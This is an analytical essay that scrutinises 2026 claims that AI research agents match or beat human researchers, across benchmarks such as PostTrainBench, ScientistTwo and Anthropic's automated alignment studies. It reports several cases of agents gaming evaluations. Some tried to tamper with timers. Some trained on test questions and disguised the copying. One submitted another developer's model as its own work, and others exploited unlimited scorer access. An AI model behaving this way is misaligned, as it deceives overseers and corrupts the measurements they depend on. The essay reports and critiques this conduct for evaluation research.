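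During its search, the system also had a slightly different goal, which was to reach the lowest loss in 25 minutes of training. The recipe that does this isn't necessarily the fastest to reach a loss of 3.28, and Si and colleagues timed only the final solution.

The system closed 48% of the gap between the starting solution and the record when the gap is measured in minutes, and 21% when it is measured as a ratio, which suits a contest where speedups multiply.

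The system did fall far short of the human record, as claimed, but the comparison is with a community rather than any one researcher. Si and colleagues reasonably treat the result as a sign of how much room for improvement remains.

Different human baselines could have changed both headlines. The post-training record would probably be well above 68.8% if the task had been an open contest for a year and a half. In pre-training, 19.7 minutes might have looked respectable compared with the results of students who had a few weeks and couldn't see the speedrun's code.

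### Record holders as baseliners

Speedrun contributors are self-selected. Ten of the first 38 account for 90% of the total speedup, so the record mostly reflects a few people with a talent for this kind of work.

Contributors also work without pay and on small budgets. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, who each used about $3,000 to $4,000 of GPU time across all their records. One started on a free online GPU and mostly ran one experiment at a time to save money. The other had a sponsor for much of the computing. People with a company's budget might have gone faster, although one of the two said the bottleneck was ideas rather than computing.

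Leaderboards also leave out failed attempts. Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One record took about 25 hours, 20 of which went on ideas that mostly failed. Nobody knows how many other people or agents tried and never set a record, so a leaderboard can't show how often either succeeds.

Each record builds on earlier ones, so the starting point affects a comparison as much as the choice of human does. An agent that starts from scratch has to repeat two years of other people's work, while one that starts from the latest record needs only a tiny gain to beat it. The fairest comparison starts the agent and the human from the same record and measures the resources each uses from there.

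In July 2026, METR used interviews and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record to estimate that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, to improve record 78, from March 2026.

The agents tried to cheat, so METR had to move the timer and the loss calculation out of their reach. The starting point had to be recent because, in earlier trials that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 recalled later improvements and applied them.

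METR retested the solutions and found that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, as much as one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

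METR sums up each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, people would have achieved about 4% with the full $10,000, far more than either agent did.

This depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% speedup costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's figure may well be too low. The six records METR asked about took an average of 24 hours, not counting background time spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor spent about 500 hours on that over the year, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The human figure also leaves out GPUs, which the agents' spending includes.

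Even at the full $10,000 budget, Opus 4.8 would be better value than people if people spent more than about $6,700 to get a 1% speedup. Whether people are better value at that budget is therefore undecided. METR's broader conclusion, that agents working alone have had little effect on the speedrun, holds for the six models it tested.

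## Published results and official models as the bar

Speedrun contributors at least worked on the same task as the agents. In many other claims, nobody attempted the task for comparison, and the human baseline is a result or model that people had already released. This saves the evaluator from paying for months of skilled work, but the people who did that work had a different budget, different aims and their own reasons to stop.

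### PostTrainBench and the official models

A base model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, for example by training it on good answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this work. Each agent got a base model, one benchmark to improve, web access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. It could use any data and training method, but wasn't allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four small base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The human baseline is the official version of each model, post-trained by its developer.

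The table compares these official versions with the models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6. It also shows the untrained base models with the standard prompt and a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model, few-shot prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
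| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

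The weighted average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training gained fewer points. With these weights, the agent's score of 23.2% means it closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones.

Much of that comes from function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for another program. Training by Opus 4.6, the best agent, closed 89% of the gap there. On the other six benchmarks it closed an average of only 27%, about the same as the 28% that the few-shot prompt closed without any training. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because base models often fail only by putting their answers in the wrong format.

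The developers of the official models had far more resources. They typically use thousands of GPU-hours and have expert teams that can try many versions. But the agent had the advantage of a narrower goal, because each of its 28 models only had to do well on one test, while an official model has to chat, reason, write code, handle several languages and behave safely.

A longer time limit might not have helped the agents much. Many stopped well before ten hours, and Opus 4.5 gained little after the fifth hour. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often finished early.

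### Where agents beat the official models

Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which an agent's model beat the official one:

| Base model and benchmark | Agent's model | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B, function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B, science questions | 33% | 31% |

The two-point difference on the science test is too small to show which result is better. It amounts to about nine of the 448 questions, and a score near 32% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 33% was also selected from the results of several agents and repeated runs. Random guessing would score 25%.

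The function-calling leads are much larger but also not typical. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89%, averaged only 30.8% on function calling across the four base models. Even Opus 4.6, the best agent at this task, averaged nine points below the official versions.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max also repeatedly trained on the function-calling test itself. The dataset's public copy has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent often failed to notice. An AI judge checked every run for such violations and gave any run it caught the base model's score. The 89% should therefore not come from training on the test, but Rank and colleagues warn that the judge can miss cases.

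In a later round of testing, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, and eight of those flags were on the coding benchmark. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted an official model as its own work.

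A flagged run receives the base model's score, so these violations lower the agents' averages. Opus 4.6 made 12 runs on the coding benchmark. If the eight flags there were on different runs and the base models had similar scores, its four clean runs averaged roughly 48%, about twice the published figure. The 23.2% overall therefore understates how well Opus 4.6 can train models, although an employer could reasonably count the cheating against it. The audit didn't cover the official models, whose developers may also have trained on data close to the test questions.

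In the version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML 2026, the best agent scores 27.9%, still below the official models' 51.1%. If the base models' average hasn't changed, the best agent now closes 47% of the gap between the base and official models, up from 36%.

The claim that agents generally lag behind official models holds for the agents tested, which had ten hours and one GPU. It is undecided for the newest models, because the agents' best score had already risen from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months. The claim that agents can beat official models on narrow tasks holds for function calling with two of the four base models, though this is based on the best results rather than typical ones.

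### AIRS-Bench and the records on old leaderboards

Unlike an official model, which has to handle many tasks, a published record on a single dataset involves only one. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with such records on 20 tasks from 17 papers. In one task, the agent has to train a model that rates how similar two sentences are. The agent gets the problem, the data and the measure of success, but no starting code.

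Lupidi and colleagues found most of their candidate tasks on the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results in ML, and kept datasets whose record was set between 2020 and 2025. They checked each number in the original paper, confirmed that the data and the measure were the same, and used a better result if they found one. They built about 100 tasks this way, then cut them to 20 to keep the benchmark accurate and affordable.

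Agents exceeded the published state of the art on four tasks and fell short on 16. These counts are for the agents as a group. Lupidi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, with several scaffolds and repeated runs, so a win may mean that just one combination succeeded.

As with old Kaggle competitions, the agents may have benefited from newer pretrained models and from contamination. Some records may also be easy to beat because researchers lost interest in the dataset. These advantages make the agents' 16 losses more convincing, but the agents ran on models that were weak even for February 2026, so the losses are limited evidence about current agents.

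The claim that agents exceeded the state of the art on four of 20 tasks is true if it means that at least one tested agent beat the best result the evaluators could find for each task. It is not known how current agents would score on the other 16. Gusev and Bernal Neira report a similar pattern outside ML on the NatureBench benchmark, where agents matched the published results on a minority of tasks from *Nature* and its sister journals.

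### ScientistTwo's 86 wins

A much bolder claim came from Google in September 2026. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that improved on 86 of 107 papers accepted at top ML conferences, with an average relative gain of 25.2% "over human state-of-the-art methods".

ScientistTwo lists the weaknesses of a paper's method and proposes ideas to fix them. It tests the most novel ideas on part of the paper's benchmark, comparing them with its own rerun of the original method. Ideas that do better move to the full benchmark, where they have to beat the paper's published result. The system revises its ideas over several rounds and selects the best one. It then removes parts of the new method one at a time to see which matter, and writes a paper.

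Nam and colleagues call this "problem-driven" discovery, but ScientistTwo starts with the accepted paper's method and code as well as the problem. It only had to improve a method that the original authors had to find. Plenty of human research also consists of improving the latest method, so this is a reasonable test of incremental work, but it doesn't show that ScientistTwo could have written the original papers.

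### How the 107 papers were chosen

The 107 papers came from three major machine-learning conferences. Of these, 64 were spotlights at ICML 2026, meaning that the conference had singled them out, 38 came from NeurIPS 2025, and five came from ICLR 2026.

The NeurIPS papers came from the benchmark of AutoSOTA, an earlier system that tunes the code of published papers. Nam and colleagues compare AutoSOTA's gains with ScientistTwo's on 33 NeurIPS papers and four ICLR papers, counting only successes. AutoSOTA therefore appears to have already beaten the published results of all 37 papers, which account for almost half of ScientistTwo's 86 wins.

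This probably inflated the success rate a little. ScientistTwo improved 37 of the 43 NeurIPS and ICLR papers (86%) and 49 of the 64 ICML spotlights (77%).

Nam and colleagues found that ScientistTwo took an average of 2.5 days and $3,765 per paper on the NeurIPS papers, including the cost of the models and rented machines. They give no such figures for the original authors, whose salaries alone probably came to much more, but those salaries also paid for the work that ScientistTwo started from.

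### What an average gain of 25.2% means

The 25.2% average covers only the 86 successes. Counting the 21 failures as zero would reduce it to about 20%. A few very large gains also raise the average well above the median gain among successes, which was 7.7%.

| Source of the papers | Improved | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 33 of 38 | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| ICLR 2026 | 4 of 5 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
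| ICML 2026 spotlights | 49 of 64 | About 35% | Not reported |
| All | 86 of 107 | 25.2% | 7.7% |

The 35% for ICML follows from the other averages.

Relative gains also depend on the metric. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% is a relative gain of 1%, but the same change cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, a gain of 50%. Averaging relative gains over 86 different problems gives the most weight to metrics that start near zero.

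Two of Nam and colleagues' examples show how much this matters. In one, ScientistTwo improved a method for making a language model forget selected data. The overall score rose from 0.705 to 0.916, a gain of 30%, but one component measure, where lower is better, rose from 0.004 to 0.071, about 18 times as high. In the other, it improved a method for forecasting time series. The average squared error fell by 2.5% but the average absolute error fell by only 0.2%, and on one of the seven datasets the original method was better by both measures.

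Nam and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash read the gains from the papers' main tables ten times, then averaged its answers. This reduces random errors, but it can't show which of several measures is the right one.

Selection may also have added to the gains, as with the system that Si and colleagues compared with the top student on a course. ScientistTwo tries many ideas on the full benchmark and reports the best one's result on that same benchmark. The original authors may have done the same, though probably with fewer ideas.

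### What the integrity audit covered

Nam and colleagues audited 49 of the 86 generated papers, which is also the number that came from the ICML spotlights. They used a procedure from *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues), which describes an earlier research system from the same group at Google. Several people worked on both systems, so this was an internal audit.

The audit had four parts:

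- Rerunning the code gave the reported scores for all 49 papers.
- None of the 49 broke the task's rules. The authors had already removed a fiftieth because its code gamed the score.
- None of the 1,814 references was invented.
- The description of the method matched the code in all 49. Before a special agent corrected the text, this was true of only 38.

These checks are useful, and few other claims about agents come with anything similar. But they mainly establish that each paper reports what its code does. A lucky result can pass if the same code reproduces it, and so can a result that is better on one measure and worse on another.

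Nam and colleagues also claim that ScientistTwo's papers get higher average ratings from AI reviewers than the human papers do. This is true of ScholarPeer, the reviewer that ScientistTwo uses to revise its drafts. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which ScientistTwo had not used, gave its papers an average of 5.7 out of 10 and the 107 human papers about 5.8. With this reviewer, ScientistTwo was slightly ahead on the NeurIPS and ICLR papers and behind on the ICML spotlights, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of its papers with human-written ones and rated the two about equal overall.

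A narrower version of the claim of 86 wins holds. According to its developers, when ScientistTwo was given a recent paper's method and code, it found a variant with better headline numbers on the same benchmark about four times in five, typically by less than 10%. The 25.2% figure is a poor summary of those gains. The claim of higher review ratings does not hold for the 107 papers as a whole when the independent reviewer's ratings are used.

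### Why MLS-Bench gives a less favourable picture

In *ScientistTwo*, agents usually beat the human method. In Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, they usually don't.

MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas of ML. In each, the agent must invent a better version of one component, such as an optimiser, while the rest of the code stays fixed. Its version has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The agent can read the full code of at least three human methods, including the strongest that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. They reran every human method inside the benchmark and rejected a task's set-up if a method didn't reach its published performance.

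On each measurement, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. A task's score is the geometric mean across its settings, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. An agent that scores 50, 50 and 5 in three settings gets 23 instead of 35.

The best agent, Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, against 42.6 for the best human methods. The humans' average is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. Opus 4.6 was ahead of the human methods in optimisation (50.1 to 41.3) and robotics (45.6 to 41.7). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead in deep learning and, by 0.1 points, in language models. The best agents in each area together averaged 39.5, still below the humans.

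MLS-Bench and ScientistTwo disagree partly because they score results differently. ScientistTwo's headline figure counts wins, so a 1% gain counts as much as a 100% gain, and a failure of any size is only a missed win. MLS-Bench averages scores, and a bad failure lowers the average far more than a narrow win raises it. An agent that scored 55 on half of the tasks and 17 on the other half would average 36, the same as Opus 4.6, even though it beat most of the human methods on half of the tasks.

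The agents in MLS-Bench also had much less opportunity to search. They could take 20 actions and run three tests, with no web access. The whole benchmark takes about 705 GPU-hours. That is about five per task, or roughly $15 per task at the prices Rank and colleagues assume. ScientistTwo cost about 250 times as much per paper, although its figure includes the cost of the models. It also used a newer model, Opus 4.8, for its coding.

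A bigger budget may not explain everything. When Lyu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro many more attempts on some of the quicker tasks, its scores rose and then levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, it never matched the best human method. In another experiment, an evolutionary search repeatedly modified the most successful programs. Scores held up or improved on the settings available to the search but fell on a hidden one.

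This last result is a reason to be careful with ScientistTwo's gains. Nam and colleagues do not describe a hidden test for choosing between ideas, so some of the winning methods may not work well beyond the paper's benchmark. MLS-Bench also limits the size of the agent's model. Without this limit, some agents beat the best human method just by submitting a larger model.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents are far from reliably surpassing human-designed methods. That holds for the models they tested under these tight limits, but it is unclear whether it holds for newer agents with days to work. The two studies are compatible if agents, given enough attempts, can often improve on a published result but rarely find a method that works better everywhere.

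### How hard is a published number to beat?

A paper's result is a weak baseline if its authors stopped improving it early. Once a new method beats the previous ones, researchers gain little from another month of tuning, and they may care more about explaining the method or keeping it simple.

AutoSOTA's results suggest that simple tuning can be enough to beat a recent conference paper. Nam and colleagues looked at its changes to the five ICLR papers and found no new algorithms, only changes of a few lines to the settings. On the four papers where its gains can be compared with ScientistTwo's, AutoSOTA had a median gain of 5.0%, against 2.2% for ScientistTwo's new methods, though four papers is a tiny sample.

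ScientistTwo also improved the method from a paper on splitting text into the units that language models read. It did so three times in a row, starting each time from its own latest version, with gains of 10.9%, 9.6% and 8.2%. If the authors had pushed their method close to its limit, the second and third gains should have been much harder to find than the first.

Published scores can also be too hard to beat, because researchers mostly publish their successes. If 16 groups try equally good methods on a dataset and only the group with the highest score publishes, the published score is partly luck, like an agent's best-of-16 score. An agent with a slightly better method could still score below it.

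Rerunning the human method, as Lyu and colleagues did, removes much of the luck in a published result. ScientistTwo has to beat the published number itself, which is harder when luck improved that number.

Many groups may have tried to beat a long-standing leaderboard record, but probably nobody has yet tried to beat the result in a new paper. This difference in baselines may partly explain why agents won on four of 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench while ScientistTwo won on 86 of 107, though the difference in models probably matters more.

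### AIDE² against two years of human work

The human baseline can also be software. Weco AI, whose scaffold AIDE did well on MLE-bench in 2024, has developed a newer research agent that it uses in production. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that their system AIDE² built a research agent that matches or exceeds Weco's production agent on four benchmarks.

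AIDE² improves the scaffold without changing the model. One agent rewrites the code of a second agent, which then works on a set of ML and programming tasks with a fixed budget. If the second agent's solutions do better on hidden data, AIDE² keeps the rewrite. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Those seven changed, among other things, how the agent decides which solution to work on next and how it summarises its earlier attempts.

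Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Weco's production agent | Final AIDE² agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1511 ± 35 | 1790 ± 9 |
| MLE-bench (22 Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.722 ± 0.011 |
| FML-Bench (ML research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
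| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |

The final agent is clearly ahead on ALE-Bench. On MLE-bench and FML-Bench, the two benchmarks closest to ML research, its lead is about the size of the uncertainty or smaller. Its lead on the weather task is large, but it comes from a single task with three runs, and the production agent's results varied widely between runs.

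Even the clear win, on ALE-Bench, is weaker evidence about human designers than it seems. The starting agent, a stripped-down version of the original AIDE, already scored about the same as the production agent. Weco's developers' work in the meantime had brought little or no measurable gain on this benchmark, so their agent was easy to beat there.

Srikanth and colleagues describe the production agent as the result of "two years of human-driven R&D". They don't say how many people or hours this took, or how much of the work was meant to raise scores like these. A commercial product also has to fit existing features and run on the company's systems, and they note that the new agents are complex and could be harder to deploy. The production agent is still a respectable baseline, since it scored higher than six other research agents on FML-Bench, though the leading agents' scores were close.

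AIDE² also depended on the human work it was competing with. Its starting point came from Weco's earlier scaffold, and the production agent, running on Opus 4.7, wrote the 99 rewrites. AIDE² therefore had the help of a human-designed tool during the eight days it took to improve on human designs. Srikanth and colleagues also gave the rewriting job to an agent that AIDE² had produced partway through. After three runs each, that agent and the production agent had performed about equally well.

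Srikanth and colleagues also report that the final agent gamed the score less often than the production agent on tasks that involve speeding up low-level GPU code. The rates were 32% and 39%, a difference of about three cases out of 38.

The claim that the AI-improved agent matches or exceeds the human-designed one holds if limited to Weco's own product and these four benchmarks. On the two ML benchmarks, it matched the production agent but did not beat it. It is unclear whether AIDE² needed less effort than the human designers, because nobody has published what the designers' two years of work consisted of.

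## AI laboratories' comparisons with their own or hired researchers

An AI company can supply the people for a human baseline itself, as Anthropic did several times in 2026. In one study, two of the authors set the baseline, and in another, the company paid 28 outside researchers. In its safety reports, it estimated how many hours an expert would need to match a model's result. The people involved are usually well qualified, but the company chooses their tasks, their time limits and which scores count, and it sells the models they are competing with.

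### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their Claude agents "outperform human researchers" on an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

The problem is weak-to-strong supervision. People train today's models partly by labelling answers as good or bad. If a model becomes much more capable than the people labelling its answers, some of their labels will be wrong and the model may learn the mistakes. Researchers imitate this situation by training a strong model on labels from a weak one. A good training method makes the strong model better than the weak one.

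Wen and colleagues used a teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 64.6% has a PGR of 4.6/20, or 0.23. A method that gets it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

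In the study, two of its authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each ran its own experiments and shared findings and code with the others.

This gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it doesn't depend on a single lucky idea. Wen and colleagues describe four other ideas from the agents, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.78, and a fifth that reached 0.93.

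### What the two authors were asked to beat

The two authors spent their week tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Nobody asked the authors to look for a better method, so the study can't show how well they would have done at that.

People could probably have scored well above 0.23. One of the agents' simpler ideas, which scored 0.68, was to train the student first on the half of the data that the teacher labelled most confidently, then on all of it at a lower learning rate. One of the methods that the authors had tuned also trains on the teacher's confident labels, but it scored 0.23 at most. A researcher with another week and permission to change the method might well have found something similar to the agents' idea.

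The agents also started with the code for the human researchers' tuned methods, so their 0.97 builds on the seven days of work that produced the 0.23.

The agents also had more working time. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The costs may have been much closer. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, 112 hours would cost $16,800, excluding computing. If so, the agents achieved far more for about the same money.

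People also chose each agent's starting direction. One agent's prompt, for example, suggested studying the model's internal workings, and another's suggested giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline. That still clearly beats the baseline, but it implies a PGR below 0.69. The suggestions were vague and probably took little time to write, yet they seem to have added about 0.3 to the final score.

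### Unlimited access to the test

The agents could submit predictions to the test scorer as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scores on data the agents used to guide their search.

They considered limiting submissions, but found that only a very strict limit, such as ten over hundreds of hours, would stop the agents from gaming the score.

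Agents often gamed the task. Some exploited patterns in the data that revealed answers without the weak teacher's help. Others kept lucky training runs or used the scorer to learn about the test answers. None of the authors had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but any it missed would still count towards the score.

### Which ideas worked elsewhere

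Tests on new data are better evidence than the 0.97 result. Wen and colleagues took two ideas the agents had found on the chat task and tested them on checking maths answers and code. They could adjust the settings but not the method itself.

The best idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score is half the score on the chat task but twice the human baseline. The other idea scored 0.75 on maths and made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the student's guesses from before it was trained, which were much less accurate for code.

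Wen and colleagues also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems. The method uses the student's predictions to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, trains the student on corrected labels, and repeats the process. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet's predictions on the company's data were too weak to correct many labels, although the researchers tried only one simple way of getting those predictions.

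According to Wen and colleagues, the method Anthropic tried without success on Sonnet 4 was the agents' idea that scored 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary mistakenly calls it the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The claim that the winning method failed in production is therefore wrong, and it is still unknown whether that method would work there.

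The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that the agents outperformed human researchers. Nine agents found much better methods than two researchers got by tuning four existing ones. The agents started from human code and directions and had unlimited feedback from the test. The maths and code results show that the best idea was useful beyond one dataset. Anthropic says the result doesn't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists, because the problem was "unusually well-suited to automation".

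### Twenty-eight safety researchers and 30 ideas

In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. They also asked people for their own ideas.

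Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again.

The human baseline came from 28 researchers whom Anthropic recruited through the data company Surge AI. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each chose the failure they felt most confident about. Anthropic paid them $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea.

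The experts submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. Surge AI tracked their time and checked for originality, and another expert reviewed each proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times, using a different random seed each time.

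The researchers were well qualified and fairly paid, and their task was clear. But they never saw a result, which is the comparison's major weakness. They couldn't run their method, learn that it failed on one benchmark and fix it, as the agents did about 150 times for each failure.

### How a reasonable idea can score zero

The scoring made this restriction especially damaging. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, or zero if any share was zero or negative. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third scores zero, while one that closes 20% on all three scores 20%.

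A method scored zero if a capability check showed clear damage to the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. With the sample sizes used, the check caught drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents' winning methods often came close to that limit. All ten lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. An agent that failed the check could soften its method and resubmit, but a person whose idea slightly exceeded the limit scored zero.

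The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Only four of the seven had a human idea that passed the capability check and scored above zero, and on those the agents took an average of 8.6 hours. The other three must have averaged about 3.5 hours, which lowers the overall figure. On some of those three, any valid method that scored above zero was enough to put the agents ahead.

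Even 8.6 hours is fast. If all five agents ran for that long at the reported $4 an hour each, running the model would have cost about $170, not counting GPUs, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

Selection also favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

If 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best score will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. If p is the chance that a single score falls below some level, the chance that all 150 do is p¹⁵⁰. This equals 50% when p is 0.9954, which corresponds to a level 2.6 standard deviations above the true score. If the noise has a standard deviation of three points, the best score will typically be about eight points too high.

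The bonus grows quickly at first and then slows down:

| Equally good methods tested | Average bonus for the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 2.6 |

Picking the best score raised the human result much less. There were about four human ideas per failure. If each idea's score was the average of its three training runs, its noise would be smaller by a factor of √3, and picking the best of four would raise the score by only about 0.6 standard deviations of a single run. The agents would then appear to be ahead by about two standard deviations even if both sides' methods were equally good.

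The real effect is probably smaller. When methods differ in quality, the winner's score reflects quality as well as luck. If true quality varies twice as much as the noise, the amount luck adds to the best of 150 scores falls from 2.6 to about 1.2 standard deviations. The methods are also all tested on the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out in the comparison.

Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the 1,601 methods agents proposed involved attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was reported as a winner.

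### What the held-out tests show

A test not used in the search removes most of the selection bonus. Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark for each failure, and the top-scoring agent method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. They then took the leading method that did best on these benchmarks and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another grades the result. The method reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

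The study supports the claim that agents can find methods that reduce these failures, at least on its benchmarks and audits. But these tests compare the agents' methods with an untrained model, so they don't show whether those methods would still beat the human ideas.

A smaller experiment gives a reason for doubt. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the agents' leaderboard. Lower audit scores are safer:

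| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Obeying instructions hidden in data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audits, the benchmark winners did about as well as the methods that ranked in the middle. An idea that loses on the benchmarks could therefore work just as well in an audit, although the sample was small, with four methods for each of two failures.

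Chen and colleagues print only one pair of ideas in full, one from a person and one from an agent, both for deception. These ideas also rest on much the same insight, which is to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. They differ mainly in the details, which are much easier to get right with feedback.

Chen and colleagues say that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the researchers couldn't iterate. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas. In their summary, they write less cautiously that the researchers' methods "underperform the best AAR methods" (AAR means automated alignment researcher).

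That claim holds if it is limited to the scored benchmarks for seven failures, and to a comparison of untested human proposals with the best of about 150 methods the agents tested. It is still unknown whether the agents would beat the same 28 people if both could run experiments. A fair test would give each researcher the same GPU and 48 hours of access to scores that an agent had, then compare the best human and agent methods on new benchmarks.

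### Do the agents need human guidance?

Chen and colleagues also gave the human ideas to agents as starting points. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In another experiment, giving five agents five different human ideas made the methods more varied at first, but the agents converged after about 20 methods and their final scores were no higher.

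This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where different starting directions helped a lot. One possible reason is that every agent in the later study could read a survey of existing research, which already contained many approaches. Chen and colleagues also used a newer model.

The suggestion that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers holds if it is narrowed to guidance in the form of one written idea at the start of a run. People still chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and the benchmarks mattered a great deal. When agents worked on only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their winning method closed 71% of the gap there, but it closed only 2% on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another. The experiment also did not test a researcher who watches the results and advises the agents during the run.

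### Sonnet 5 against Anthropic's own training

The same study also compares Claude Sonnet 5's work with that of Anthropic's staff. Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

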